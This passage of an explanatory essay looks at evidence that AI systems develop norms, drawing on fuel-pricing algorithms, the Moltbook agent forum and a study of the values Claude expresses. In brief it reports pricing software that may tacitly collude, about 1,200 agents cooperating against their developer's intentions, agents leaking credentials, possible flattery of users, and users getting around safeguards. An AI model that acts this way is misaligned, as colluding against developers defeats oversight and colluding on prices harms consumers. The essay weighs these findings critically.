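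*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the German results as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's authors, wrote only that adoption "may have softened competition". Their interpretation is safer because the study observed prices, not the programs' strategies, so it cannot show whether the programs punish a rival for cutting its price. A station might instead keep its price up because it expects its rival's software to match any cut within minutes. Drivers pay more in either case, but a regulator would need to know which explanation is correct.

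Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a 2022 study of Amazon sellers that found pricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion (collusion without an agreement). *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) found only a handful of stations using AI in Sweden. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. With so few stations using AI, the Swedish data can hardly show what happens when neighbouring stations both adopt it.

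According to Truth on the Market's *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (2026), Brazilian officials studied fuel stations that used software from the company Aprix. They found a modest price increase and a risk of coordination, but did not establish a cartel and warned that other factors could explain the higher prices.

### A forum for AI agents

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch, opened in January 2026. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps a language model working on its owner's computer. At regular intervals, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

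*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,335 agents through Moltbook's first month and concluded that agents converge on the norms of their communities and "actively enforce them". If this is right, Moltbook is a very large natural example of machines developing norms among themselves.

Feng and colleagues looked for norms in the 189 communities with at least 100 posts. A program grouped each community's posts by similarity, and a language model then read the ten most typical posts in each group and judged whether they showed a clear norm. In 130 communities, it judged that at least one group did. This is good evidence that posts often follow a pattern, but not that agents maintain it. Posts might look alike because one owner's agents wrote them all, or because the underlying model tends to write that way.

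The evidence of enforcement comes from agents' complaints about spam. Agents were posting lines of code to create units of a digital token, and on 9 February these lines made up 96% of all posts. In communities unrelated to such tokens, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the spam and classed 305 of them as complaints. One agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Some complaints came from communities that the spam had not reached.

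A complaint is a reaction to deviation, so these posts come closer to showing a norm than the recurring patterns do. But Feng and colleagues do not report testing whether the complaints reduced the spam, and someone collecting tokens had little reason to care about the complaints. A language model might also object to spam anywhere, because it learned from people who do.

The same doubt applies to a study by Manik and Wang, which *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) describes. They found that potentially risky posts drew more norm-enforcing replies than neutral ones. A model that has learned in training to warn people about risky instructions would probably do so without a community. Researchers could check by showing the same posts to agents that had never used Moltbook. *Got a Secret?* (2026) also describes enforcement on the site as inconsistent, so the replies were not dependable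 protection.

### Whether the agents influenced one another

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that Moltbook has many of the same statistical regularities as human forums. For example, a few agents and posts account for much of the activity and attention. But two other studies found little sign that the agents responded to one another.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents learn from approval. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the most and least popular, and checked whether its next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones. They then repeated the calculation with the popularity scores randomly shuffled. The real scores predicted the agents' later posts no better than the shuffled ones. Commenting on a post also did not make an agent's later posts more similar to that post.

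The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. It found that 91.4% of post authors never commented under their own posts. Interaction went both ways in only 3.3% of pairs of agents, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. The travel community contained nothing about travel. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things.

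| Study | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Does a community have a recurring kind of post? | 130 of 189 do |
| Feng and colleagues | Do agents complain about token spam? | 305 of 886 posts discussing it do |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Does a community keep to a few subjects? | 12 of 863 do |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Do agents vote against comments? | 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments |
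| Li and colleagues | Do agents move towards what others approve of? | No more than chance would predict |

A community of daily reflections on all sorts of subjects would have a recurring type of post but no topic of its own. Agents can also complain in writing without ever downvoting.

The studies conflict on the effect of upvotes. Feng and colleagues report that 71% of 9,214 agents strayed further from their own profile descriptions after their most popular post, and attribute this to the upvotes. But agents' posts and comments tended to stray from their profiles over time anyway, and Feng and colleagues do not report how far they would have strayed without the upvotes. Li and colleagues make such a comparison using shuffled scores, so their result is more convincing. However, their data end on 8 February, and agents might need longer to adapt.

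Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed the site until mid-June. Of the 2,612 agents they observed for at least four weeks, 65% repeated themselves more over time, but only 45% moved closer to what other agents were writing.

Weak enforcement made the site less safe. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that ten accounts produced about a fifth of the material the researchers classed as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Those accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Agents also published passwords and other credentials, and Moltbook's users did little to stop them. The owners whose data leaked were outsiders, because the forum was not built for them to take part in.

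### Owners and instructions

People had a great deal of influence over the agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Many owners keep adjusting them. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners, and 50 had changed their agent's setup. One owner they interviewed started his agent on the cost of food, then broadened its subject to finance when it became repetitive.

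In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent acting alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and an owner who tells it when to post will make the intervals less regular. The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treats as human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

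Li also traced six themes that attracted worldwide attention, including the religion and the hostility to humans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence. Li could classify only four of the six first posters by timing, and about 85% of all the accounts fell outside the autonomous group, so four accounts picked at random would all fall outside it about half the time.

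Irregular timing does not prove that a person was involved, either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents were active at irregular times, but many acted several times a minute, which suggests scripts working in bursts. Li checked the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents had to log in again, but reports in one place that the irregular accounts returned first and in another that the regular ones did. The percentages are therefore rough, but they are enough to cast doubt on the claim that the agents founded a religion.

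Moltbook's instructions also shaped what agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of the files that agents download and compared behaviour before and after six changes. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of actions in that period fell from 33 to 4. The limit alone explains this drop, without any norm among the agents. Moltbook had also long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, with little effect. After it made upvoting a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

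These comparisons have no control group, and one of the effects largely disappears once the change in total posting is considered. After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion in its main community, such posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that other posts fell by about 79% at the same time. The ban itself may therefore have had very little effect.

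Moltbook would struggle to pass the tests for a norm that Anagnou and Salge propose. Nobody has restarted it to see whether other customs would develop, or removed the agents' votes and replies to see which patterns would survive. Moltbook may be better evidence of how agents behave when they have little reason to care about one another than of what they could do together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated with one another against their developer's intentions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) leaves open whether they enforced norms among themselves.

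### The values Claude expresses to its users

The most encouraging evidence comes from ordinary conversations. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. They kept the roughly 308,000 in which the answer called for judgement and not just facts. A language model then listed the values Claude expressed in each conversation and noted how Claude responded to the user's values. For example, an answer that helps someone word an apology might express the value of repairing a relationship.

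The researchers found 3,307 different values. Helpfulness, professionalism and transparency were among the most common. Claude strongly supported the user's values in about 28% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in about 3%, typically when the user wanted something harmful. Values such as dominance appeared rarely, probably in conversations where users had got around Claude's safeguards.

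So a deployed model's learned values often match what its users want, but the model does not go along with everything. The study is much closer to real use than a questionnaire because the users brought their own problems. However, it covers only what Claude wrote, mostly in chats where it could do little else. The researchers also raise the possibility that agreement with a user is flattery. If a man wants help drafting a harsh letter to his sister, an answer that supports his values may please him without helping either of them. The study did not track what happened afterwards to users or to people like the sister.

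A further weakness of the measurement is that a Claude model did the classifying. Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, which may make them more likely to classify an answer as showing helpfulness. The result also cannot be credited to the bottom-up approach alone, because Anthropic trains Claude partly on written principles.

### What the cases have in common

People influenced the machines' norms in all of these cases. Twitter users fed Tay abusive language, fuel companies chose software that served their profits, owners wrote their agents' personalities, and Anthropic selected the values it wanted Claude to have. The systems tended to serve whoever could shape or reward them. This was good for most of Claude's users but bad for German drivers, who could buy less petrol or go elsewhere but had no say in how the software learned.

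It is unclear how much of the behaviour came from training, from instructions or from the machines' interactions with one another. Trials could settle some of this. A fuel company could introduce its software at randomly chosen stations first and let researchers test how the software responds when a rival cuts its price. Moltbook could hide votes from half its agents and see whether they behaved differently. Companies would have to cooperate with such trials, and they may not want to know the results.

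The cases are also poor evidence of how common such behaviour is. Tay and Moltbook became famous because they were strange, and the German study was possible because detailed fuel price records existed. Thousands of other systems may treat outsiders better or worse without anyone recording it.
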